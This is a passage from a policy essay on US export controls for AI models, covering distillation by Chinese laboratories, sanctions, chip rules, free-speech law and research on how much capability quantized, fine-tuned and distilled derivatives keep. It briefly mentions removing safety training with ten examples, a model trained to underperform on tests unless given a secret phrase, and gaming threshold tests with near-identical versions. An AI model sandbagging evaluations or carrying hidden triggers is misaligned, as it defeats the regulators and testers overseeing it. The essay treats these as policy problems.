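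The essay's other reply is an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release of the source code. Treating the possibility of distillation as a release of the model would therefore be inconsistent.

The comparison with object code is most useful for foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code to another country is an ordinary export, so for a user in Brazil the issue is what crossed the border, which was only text. The comparison favors Commerce in one respect, because reverse engineering aims to recover the original program, whereas distillation recovers none of the teacher's weights.

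Still, "potential access" is a poor description of what a laboratory has done once it has collected 13 million exchanges. BIS could reasonably say that such a laboratory has taken something of value, whatever the correct legal term for it. That would justify a rule about bulk extraction, but not one that stops a lawyer in Toronto from asking Fable to check a contract.

Rozenshtein suggests treating individual answers as the export instead. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify as technology, and the user receives them. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not their answers, and that he identified no controlled item that the answers would help anyone make. A narrower order could avoid both objections, but it would do little about distillation, because a student model can learn a great deal from answers that are individually harmless.

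Sanctions law is more promising in one way, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion has argued that this exemption protects Fable and its outputs. A new statute would give the government a much stronger legal basis for controlling access to models for more than a few weeks.

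### Penalties for the distillers

Even if access is hard to control in advance, the government can punish firms that obtain it dishonestly. Just Security proposes imposing penalties in stages, with published conditions for easing them, such as a verifiable promise to stop the campaigns and close the fake accounts.

Just Security's proposal would start by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted recipients. To list a company, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. It listed the Chinese developer Zhipu AI on such grounds in January 2025.

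A listing would make it harder for these companies to buy chips, but it might not stop them from querying Claude. If using a hosted model is not an export, export rules do not cover it. Some Chinese companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. BIS has been reluctant to list companies at all. As of July 2026, it had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures that S&P Global attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

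The next stage would be a new sanctions programme under IEEPA. The president could forbid American cloud companies from renting training capacity to the listed laboratories, and freeze the American assets of executives, engineers and proxy operators who took part in the campaigns. If the laboratories persisted, the government would block nearly all dealings with them and threaten foreign companies that supplied them. The proxy operators look like the best early target, because one network can serve many customers and sanctioning it does not require confronting a national champion. China could respond to the later stages by restricting rare earth exports, for which the United States has few substitutes.

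Prosecutors have options too, but each has a weakness. A trade-secrets charge depends on whether a model's answers can be trade secrets when any paying customer can get them. A charge of unauthorised access fits the fake accounts better, but a defendant who stays in China will not face trial.

Congress has considered a bill specifically about distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). Members introduced it on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. At that stage both chambers still had to pass it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them. The list would name organisations, so a company could be on it while its model remained free for anyone to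 use.

### Chips and foreign data centres

Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia's advanced chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. Members of Congress were already showing more interest in restricting this in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). On 19 November, without waiting for new legislation, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains. Because the rule applies to the chips, which BIS has controlled for years, BIS seems not to have had to argue that renting a processor is an export.

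The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Licensing data centres would do much less to stop distillation itself, because the training jobs are too small to find that way. At the processor speed in the earlier examples, one processor can train the 7-billion-weight student on its billion tokens of answers in 29 hours. Training a 70-billion-weight student on 16 billion tokens takes 6.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 4,700 processor-hours, which a hundred processors can do in two days.

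However, so little text is enough only if the student model is already competent. Training the 70-billion-weight model from scratch took nearly a thousand times as many processor-hours. Chip controls can affect that initial training and can also limit how many customers a laboratory serves afterwards.

This is why several people who want action on distillation also want stricter chip controls. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the White House address the link between the two. Uren considers chip restrictions the government's most effective tool and regrets that Kratsios left them out of his memorandum. As evidence, he cites DeepSeek's V4 model, which was delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's processors before going back to Nvidia's.

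### A student model that already exists

All of these measures act on people and equipment, so they are most effective before anyone has made the student model. If a laboratory has already distilled one through fake accounts, but keeps the weights and sells access, the government can still cut off its chips, sanction it and deter its customers. A court could in principle order the laboratory to delete the model as a remedy for the fraud, if it had some power over the laboratory. Once the laboratory publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, and most of those who do will have committed no fraud.

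*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control when weights become public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be something that users of a published model still need from somebody else, and what they need depends mostly on the model's size. At four bits per weight, a distilled model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 GB and runs on a good laptop, which leaves hardly any chokepoint. At the same precision, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB. Few people own a machine that can run it, so most will use it through a hosting company. The government can regulate that company and license sales of the chips it uses.

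American officials have begun to consider measures of this kind. Lawfare describes a debate over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Making hosts liable goes well beyond punishing misconduct, because the host has usually done nothing wrong except offer a model that somebody else made improperly. Officials would also have to specify which models a host must refuse. They could ban all models from certain countries, including many that were not distilled from other models. They could ban models descended from American ones, which would mean that models inherit controls, or ban models that prove dangerous in testing, which would mean judging each model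 on its own. A policy of controlling access and conduct gives officials no way to choose among these options.

A licence on the original weights can similarly restrict derivatives. The Singapore firm that fine-tuned and quantized the 70-billion-weight model got the original under licence. If the licence forbids the firm to pass on modified versions without permission, the government can present this as a rule about conduct, but the effect on the firm is the same as inherited control. A later buyer who obtains the compressed model in good faith isn't bound by that condition and can resell the model freely, whereas under a full rule of inheritance the buyer would need a licence too.

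How much this gap matters depends on the government's aim. If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, an old student model matters little. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, and a model distilled from last year's teacher will not help anyone catch up with the models released next year. Controls on access and chips that lengthen the lag would be useful even if every existing student model stayed in circulation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposed the June order, concedes that export controls can create "friction and time".

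The concern that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is different, because a distilled model with that ability is as dangerous five years after it is published as on the first day, even if better models have since appeared. Distillation may also weaken the safeguards that the original model's developer built in. Punishing the distiller may deter the next campaign, but it doesn't remove the copies already on other people's computers.

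## The case for judging each model on its own, or leaving derivatives free

Export control lists mostly describe items by what they can do. An entry for machine tools specifies how accurately a tool must cut before it needs a licence, and it does not cover a less accurate tool, wherever the design came from. Some critics of inheritance want to treat AI models the same way, so that a derivative needs a licence only if it meets the listed standard itself. Others would leave derivatives free of controls even if some are dangerous, because they expect control to fail or its burdens to outweigh its benefits.

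### Testing a model instead of tracing it

Controls based on ancestry can restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A small student model that learned only contract law from a dangerous teacher is harmless, yet it would inherit the teacher's controls. A model trained from scratch may be able to break into company networks, but a rule based on descent would not cover it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, complains that the policy fight "concerns less what AI can do than who may build it".

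BIS has already judged chips on their own merits. In October 2022 it restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800, which was legal because they fell below the threshold. A year later BIS decided that they were still too useful and rewrote the rule to cover them, which stopped further shipments. A similar correction for model weights would do much less, because anyone who received a file before the change could keep copying it.

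Judging each model on its own would require a standard based on measured ability. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, came close to this. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, it would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme hazards, such as helping someone build a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. Developers who could not certify this would have had to take precautions against misuse. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, took a related approach in its 2024 report on open-weight models, which considered marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models and ordinary tools.

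Governments can run such tests quickly, at least for hacking. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a preliminary assessment of the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the assessment. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

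If BIS listed any model that succeeds in at least five of ten attempts, the strongest closed models would need a licence but K3 would not. A quantized copy of a closed model would need one only if it still succeeded at least five times.

The testers would first have to switch off or remove a model's safeguards, as the two institutes did for the closed American models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undermined a model's safety training. A model that refuses to attack a network could therefore be retrained to do so within a day. A dishonest maker could also train a model to do badly on the test unless the user types a secret phrase.

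Cost is a problem mainly because there are so many models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of one attempt at a similar simulated attack at about £65. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. At that price, ten attempts with each model would cost about £1.3 billion, and nearly all the money would be spent on models far too weak to matter. Officials would need a cheap way to decide which models to test, and an obvious one is to check whether a model descends from a dangerous parent.

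### Equivalent models abroad

Controlling an item is of little use if buyers can get its equal elsewhere, and American export law already allows for this. Under the EAR, an item has "foreign availability" if one of comparable quality is actually available from a foreign source in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Published weights meet the quantity requirement because one download can supply a whole country, so the dispute is over whether their quality is comparable.

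With K3, the answer depends heavily on the purpose of the control. K3 may be a good enough substitute for a closed American model for a firm that wants to check contracts, but in July 2026 it was not one for hacking. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the gap as real but narrowing, so a control justified by these figures would need frequent review.

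An equivalent also has to be small enough for the buyer to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 TB even at four bits each, so it can't replace a 35 GB quantized model for a buyer with only one processor.

The argument becomes circular if derivatives are free of controls. Someone could distill a controlled model, publish the resulting model abroad, and then cite it as the foreign equivalent that makes the original control pointless. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Moonshot's K3 may itself derive partly from an American model.

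An August 2026 article in Just Security argues more broadly that export controls can no longer decide who leads in AI when developers on every continent share, fine-tune and adapt open models. But it accepts that controls "may buy time", and for some purposes time is enough. For example, a hospital is safer if it has six more months to repair its software before attackers get a better hacking tool.

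### The burden on people who adapt models

Most countries cannot train a leading model. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors needed for AI. For countries that can't train their own, downloading a smaller model and adapting it to local needs is one of the few alternatives. Researchers also depend on modified models. They had to make derivatives to run the ten-example experiment that showed how fragile safeguards are.

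Licensing would be slow for developers who update their models often. The EAR allow up to 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the president. A small company that improves its fine-tuned model every two weeks could have six versions waiting at once, with the oldest obsolete before anyone approved it.

These are good reasons not to control derivatives of published models, which the American rules have so far excluded at the parent level. They are weaker reasons to exempt derivatives of closed models. If only derivatives of closed models inherited controls, nearly all of Hugging Face's two million models would be unaffected, and most firms that needed a licence would already have one for the parent.

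A small firm may not know whether its model has a controlled ancestor. Suppose it merges ten models from the internet, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having an undisclosed controlled ancestor. The chance that at least one has such an ancestor is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. BIS can impose civil penalties on an exporter who broke the rules unknowingly, so the firm would risk a penalty over ancestry it had no practical way to investigate.

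A government could fix this by penalising only exporters who knew, or had good reason to know, of the controlled ancestor. Parts of the EAR already depend on what the exporter knew, and they count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A knowledge requirement would protect honest firms but weaken the control, since a thief could pass a model to an innocent buyer, who could then export it freely. It would also reward exporters for keeping poor records, unless the government required them to ask about a model's origins.

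Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot call American developers' use of scraped text fair use and Chinese distillation a "malicious attack". The comparison also bears on what counts as a derivative model. If learning from a text makes a model its derivative, then every language model derives from millions of people's writing; otherwise, it is hard to see why a chatbot's text should be treated differently.

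Like the allies' objection to the reach of American controls, this is a much stronger argument against controlling distilled models than against controlling quantized copies. A government could reasonably control only the quantized copies, though heavily retrained models would still be hard to classify.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards sources that are harder to monitor, such as informal channels, smuggled chips and foreign providers. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns employees ignoring their employers' rules, which is quite different from firms evading export law. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is more relevant. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without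 warning or any contractual remedy, and they recommend open-weight models as one hedge against a repeat.

How much visibility a government would lose depends on how people were using the models before. A hosting company can see its customers' activity, so driving them away from it reduces visibility. Nobody can see what a person does with a downloaded model on a laptop, whether or not the model is legal. Gomes would distribute weights widely but build checks into the processors that run them, so he does not want to leave derivatives wholly free. His proposal resembles Khawam's argument for controlling chokepoints.

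### From encryption code to model weights

Americans who oppose controls on weights can also appeal to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require a speaker to get official permission before speaking. If sharing weights is speech, requiring an export licence for it looks like a prior restraint.

The argument comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or a paper describing the method, and he sued. A district court ruled that source code is a language for expressing ideas, much like mathematical or musical notation.

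In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls, so the panel reviewed the EAR. It found that cryptographers use source code to communicate with one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. The panel expressly declined to extend its ruling to object code. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the full court ruled.

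Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The following year, the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

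Weights are a much harder case for the free-speech side. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other but use weights to make machines act. Even an expert cannot read a message in billions of numbers. Rozenshtein also argues that weights do not become speech just because they convey information about the model, borrowing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that handing over a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

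One essay in Lawfare calls language models a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict as little as possible. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI outputs are speech, and that the alternative is to let the government decide which outputs AI systems may give. The legal scholar Alexander Tsesis argues that outputs are not speech, because machines lack human consciousness and intention (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026)).

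The dispute over outputs may not settle much about weights, because a right to read a model's answers doesn't include a right to receive its weights, and most people use models through a company's servers. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all.

No court has settled whether model weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), proposes that any licensing regime for weights include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

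Courts developed such protections in cases about film censorship, beginning with *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965. Mark and Scher list similar ones for AI: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. Officials might, for example, have a few weeks to test a fine-tuned model against a published threshold. If they refused a licence, they would have to go to court promptly and show that the model was dangerous.

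Ordinary export licensing works differently. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, and Lutnick's June letter set no standard that Anthropic's models could have met. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a law authorising a licensing scheme for AI models.

Judging each model on its own would be easier to defend in court than making derivatives inherit controls. If judges treated a licence requirement as regulating what a model does, with some effect on speech, the government would have to show that the rule serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more than that aim requires. A rule limited to models that help people make weapons would meet this standard fairly easily, but one that also restricts their harmless descendants would need a further justification, such as the difficulty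 of telling harmless descendants from dangerous ones quickly enough.

This argument would not help the firm in Singapore, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. It mainly protects Americans who publish or export derivatives, and perhaps Americans who want to receive them.

### Whether a fine-tuner has a better claim

A person who fine-tunes a model may have more to express than the company that first trained it, since nobody at that company read most of the trillions of tokens in the first training run. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how people who want a model to reflect certain views collect data expressing those views and train on it until the outputs match. The law firm Benesch compares fine-tuning to a search engine's editorial judgment about which results to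 show. Lawfare gives the example of retraining a model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. The person retraining it chose those lyrics for a reason, and an audience could recognise the result.

The first developer usually fine-tunes its model too, and may write a long document about the values the model should have. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems. Any First Amendment claim should therefore depend on the kind of work, whoever does it. Choosing what views a model should express is closer to speech than choosing how many bits to store for each weight, so a person who only quantizes a model has hardly any such claim.

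Even a fine-tuner with a definite message has expressed it most clearly in the training data, which people can read. The data and code would probably remain protected as speech even if the finished weights were not, and the fine-tuner could publish the method for others to use on any model they lawfully had. A fine-tuner therefore seems to have a somewhat stronger claim than the first developer against a rule aimed at a model's opinions, but little extra protection against a rule aimed at an inherited ability to attack computer networks. Otherwise, anyone could free a model from export controls by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose, such as writing show tunes.

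### Copies that leave before anyone tests them

The main objection to judging each model afresh, and the reason inheritance is attractive, is that a controlled model can leave the country in altered form before anyone has judged it. Under the EAR, exporters normally classify their own items, and BIS can punish them later if they get it wrong. The holder of a quantized copy could declare that it falls below the standard and send it abroad. The preliminary tests of K3 took a week and covered only hacking. By the time officials had tested the quantized file, there might be copies in a dozen countries.

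Leaving derivatives free would make the parent's control even easier to avoid, because the sender would not need to make a false declaration. The control would apply only to people who sent the file unchanged.

Retesting derivatives only after a large change would not help. Gomes notes that under European guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on new duties only if the modification is significant, yet removing safeguards takes almost no computing. A small change can greatly affect safety while barely affecting capability, and someone sending a disguised copy wants its capability to stay the same.

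The government could instead require a test before export. It could hardly require this for every model, so it would probably start with derivatives of models already controlled. Each derivative would then be controlled from its creation until it passed. Supporters of the own-merits test might accept this because weak derivatives would still be freed from controls, but whether a model needed a test before export would depend on its ancestry.

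A developer could also evade control by submitting several near-identical versions of a model for testing. Suppose a quantized model has a 60 per cent chance of completing the simulated attack on each attempt, and BIS controls any model that succeeds at least five times in ten. By luck alone, the model will succeed four times or fewer in about 17 per cent of tests. If the developer submits three versions, the chance that at least one escapes control is about 42 per cent, and with ten versions it is 84 per cent. Raising the number of attempts to 100 and the threshold to 50 successes cuts the chance that a single version escapes to below 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten does is still about 16 per cent. Officials could prevent this by pooling the results of near-identical versions, but they would need to know which models share a parent.

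These tricks work because a quantized or lightly fine-tuned model is nearly the same as the listed model. They give officials much less reason to assume that a distilled model is dangerous, since it may have learned the original's hacking skills or only its prose style.

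## How much of the parent's capability a derivative keeps

If derivatives inherited export controls, officials would be treating a model's origin as evidence of what it can do. Researchers have tested that evidence by giving parent models and their derivatives the same problems and comparing their scores. Most of the problems are in mathematics, coding and science, and few involve hacking or biology. Using these results to set export policy therefore requires assuming that derivatives keep dangerous skills about as well as ordinary ones.

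### Quantized copies

Quantizing a model from 16 bits per weight to 8 usually reduces its capability very little. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which compared several ways of quantizing fairly small models, found that the best 8-bit methods mostly stayed within 2.5 per cent of the original's accuracy. Results at 4 bits depended much more on the method and the task.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a larger evaluation by a team at Huawei, tested models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Weights could be reduced to 4 bits with essentially no loss of accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, provided the intermediate results of the calculation stayed at 16 bits. Lower precision carried a significant risk of losing accuracy.

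*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports scores at each precision for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. GSM8K is a set of multi-step school arithmetic problems.

| Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
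| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

The 4-bit copy keeps 97 per cent of the original's score on MMLU and 90 per cent on GSM8K. At 3 bits it keeps over three-quarters of its MMLU score but less than a fifth of its GSM8K score, and at 2 bits it does no better than guessing. Arithmetic probably degrades first because one mistake in the working makes the answer wrong. Earlier studies, which *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, also found that mathematics and code suffer more than factual recall, though they used only English tests. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an average score can hide a sharp loss in reasoning or knowledge, and that differences between methods, tasks and model sizes are greatest at 3 bits.

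Small losses could matter more on long tasks. If a model gets each step of the simulated 32-step network attack right 98.5 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the attack in 62 per cent of attempts. If quantization lowers its reliability to 97.5 per cent per step, it completes the attack in 44 per cent of attempts, and a control that applies at five successes in ten would probably no longer cover it.

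Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so that calculation is pessimistic. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models that used software tools to process data, and found no clear loss of performance at 4 bits. A Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion weights scored 81.3 per cent at 16 bits and 80.0 per cent at 4 bits, and the 4-bit version fits in about 6.5 GB. But the test was noisy and could have missed a modest loss, since at one of the three model sizes compared, the 4-bit version scored eight points higher than the original.

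A quantized model may need more text to reach the same answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that low-bit models wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems the original could solve, especially at 3 bits. The Huawei team had found no such increase. At 2 bits, small errors build up over a long chain until the answer fails, but *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that targeted fixes closed much of the gap. If that work continues, officials shouldn't assume a 2-bit copy is harmless.

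The number of bits is an unreliable guide to how much capability a quantized model keeps. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size as the hypothetical parent. Quantizing it to 4 bits reduced its accuracy from 95.3 per cent to 92.1 per cent and its peak memory use from 148 GB to 54 GB. At 8 bits, its accuracy was only 65.1 per cent, and a related model's fell from 94.8 per cent to 11.2 per cent. Since other studies find 8 bits safer than 4, the particular 8-bit method probably caused these losses. Regulators can't rely on such failures, because a maker who notices a bad copy can try another method.

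*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models perform best for a given total number of bits. Someone with 35 GB of memory would therefore generally do better with a model of 70 billion weights at 4 bits than one of 17.5 billion at 16 bits.

All of these models are much smaller than the leading closed ones. *Towards Green AI* found that larger models tolerate low precision better, so it is quite safe to extrapolate that a 4-bit copy of a frontier model probably keeps at least as much of its parent's ability as a 4-bit copy of a smaller one does.

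### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Fine-tuning can give a model skills that its parent lacked. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) started with a Qwen model that correctly counted a given letter in a list of words 27.3 per cent of the time. Training an adapter on 39,600 worked examples raised this to 97.6 per cent. They also taught the model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a function it could not have met in its original training. Before training, the model gave an answer in the right format on 3 of 3,000 attempts. After 50,000 examples, its predictions explained 92 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

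Export controls don't cover counting letters, but the result matters for inheritance because an official who had tested only the parent would have missed both skills. A derivative can need tighter control than its parent, and officials can't tell when it does from its descent alone.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise, which researchers call forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and elementary science. LoRA is the kind of adapter that adds two thin tables of weights to each big one. On the whole, models with adapters learned less of the new subject than fully fine-tuned models and lost less of their other abilities. One exception was a large adapter that matched full fine-tuning on one set of coding exercises and still forgot less.

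*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same difference in a small older model, even when both methods were equally accurate on the new task. Adapters could forget more with a high learning rate, meaning large changes at each step of training. Makers can also limit forgetting deliberately. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) did so in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a penalty during training. The penalty worked better when more datasets represented the skills to be preserved.

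Forgetting is therefore a weak reason to exempt fine-tuned models from export controls. A developer who wants to keep the parent's abilities has several ways to do so, and a customer who receives an adapter alongside the parent can use the original model by not loading the adapter.

A derivative is less likely to keep the developer's safeguards than the parent's abilities. Qi and colleagues found that training on ten examples can be enough to undermine the safeguards. Some protections were never in the weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its first widely known reasoning model, the company's own service uses a second model to review suspicious conversations. Anyone running the weights elsewhere has to set up their own review system.

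### DeepSeek's students

In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 and six student models distilled from it. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek taught it to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. To make the students, the company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples collected from R1, without reinforcement learning.

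The experiment is unusually informative because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning alone to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the same size as one of the students. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Teacher | 32-billion-weight student | Same size, reinforcement learning alone |
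|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student's scores were between 87 and 97 per cent of its teacher's. But that overstates how much it inherited, because Qwen's developers had already trained it on a great deal of text. The last column roughly shows what the same starting model could have scored without a teacher. Relative to those scores, distillation closed 78 per cent of the gap to the teacher on AIME and 43 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

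The distillation also took little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that text once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1.

Smaller distilled models kept less of the parent's capability, and the loss varied by subject. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it scored 33.8 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for GPT-4o and about 25 per cent for guessing. A model that small can apparently learn a method for competition mathematics but can't store much science. An official who saw only its mathematics score would badly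 overestimate its overall capability.

### Distillation since then

More recent experiments have used closed commercial models as teachers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained on worked solutions by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on the GSM8K maths test rose from 0.8 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, depending on the teacher. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to just 3.4 per cent. The starting score of below 1 per cent suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form before this training, so part of the gain is probably formatting.

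On MATH, a harder set of problems, the worked solutions helped much less. The student scored 12 to 16 per cent with them and 11 per cent without. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text. So when companies hide a model's full reasoning from customers, as some now do partly to discourage distillation, they make the model harder to copy this way but don't prevent it.

A student can also have several teachers. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five frontier models to predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to, then trained an 8-billion-weight student on their scores. The student kept 90 per cent of the combination's advantage over a simple baseline and did about as well as the best single teacher. Its design mattered more than the amount of data, since tripling the training data had barely improved an earlier, simpler version.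 The task is very narrow, so the result is weak evidence about general ability, but it shows that a small model can equal a frontier model at one thing. Such a model may also have five parents, and it isn't obvious which one's controls it should inherit.

### How much of a rival's progress distillation explains

American accusations against Chinese laboratories made this a political question. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects examines the volumes of text that Anthropic disclosed and considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have mattered. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, rather than the 1,000 in the earlier estimate, and arrives at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much text could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, the openly documented Olmo 3 model used 20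 billion tokens for its main round of fine-tuning. Even so, Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities, and points out that text from a stronger model sometimes makes a student model worse.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a laboratory approach the frontier with several times less computation, but not ten times less, which is about the disadvantage that many Chinese developers face. It calls the evidence patchy. The DeepSeek students' results imply savings of a hundredfold or more when judged on MATH alone, but only severalfold on GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

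*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that a teacher's answers mostly give a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Zyphra distills models too, so the writer has direct experience of the practice and a stake in it. DeepSeek's results support the argument for large models. Its first version of R1 had no worked examples to start from, and reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, almost the final model's 79.8. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its original training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even the first version had some outside teaching.

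These findings are compatible with the 32-billion-weight experiment, in which distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning. Laboratories with a smaller model or less computing power gain a lot from a teacher model, but a laboratory that already has a strong large model can do without one. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, likewise told DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

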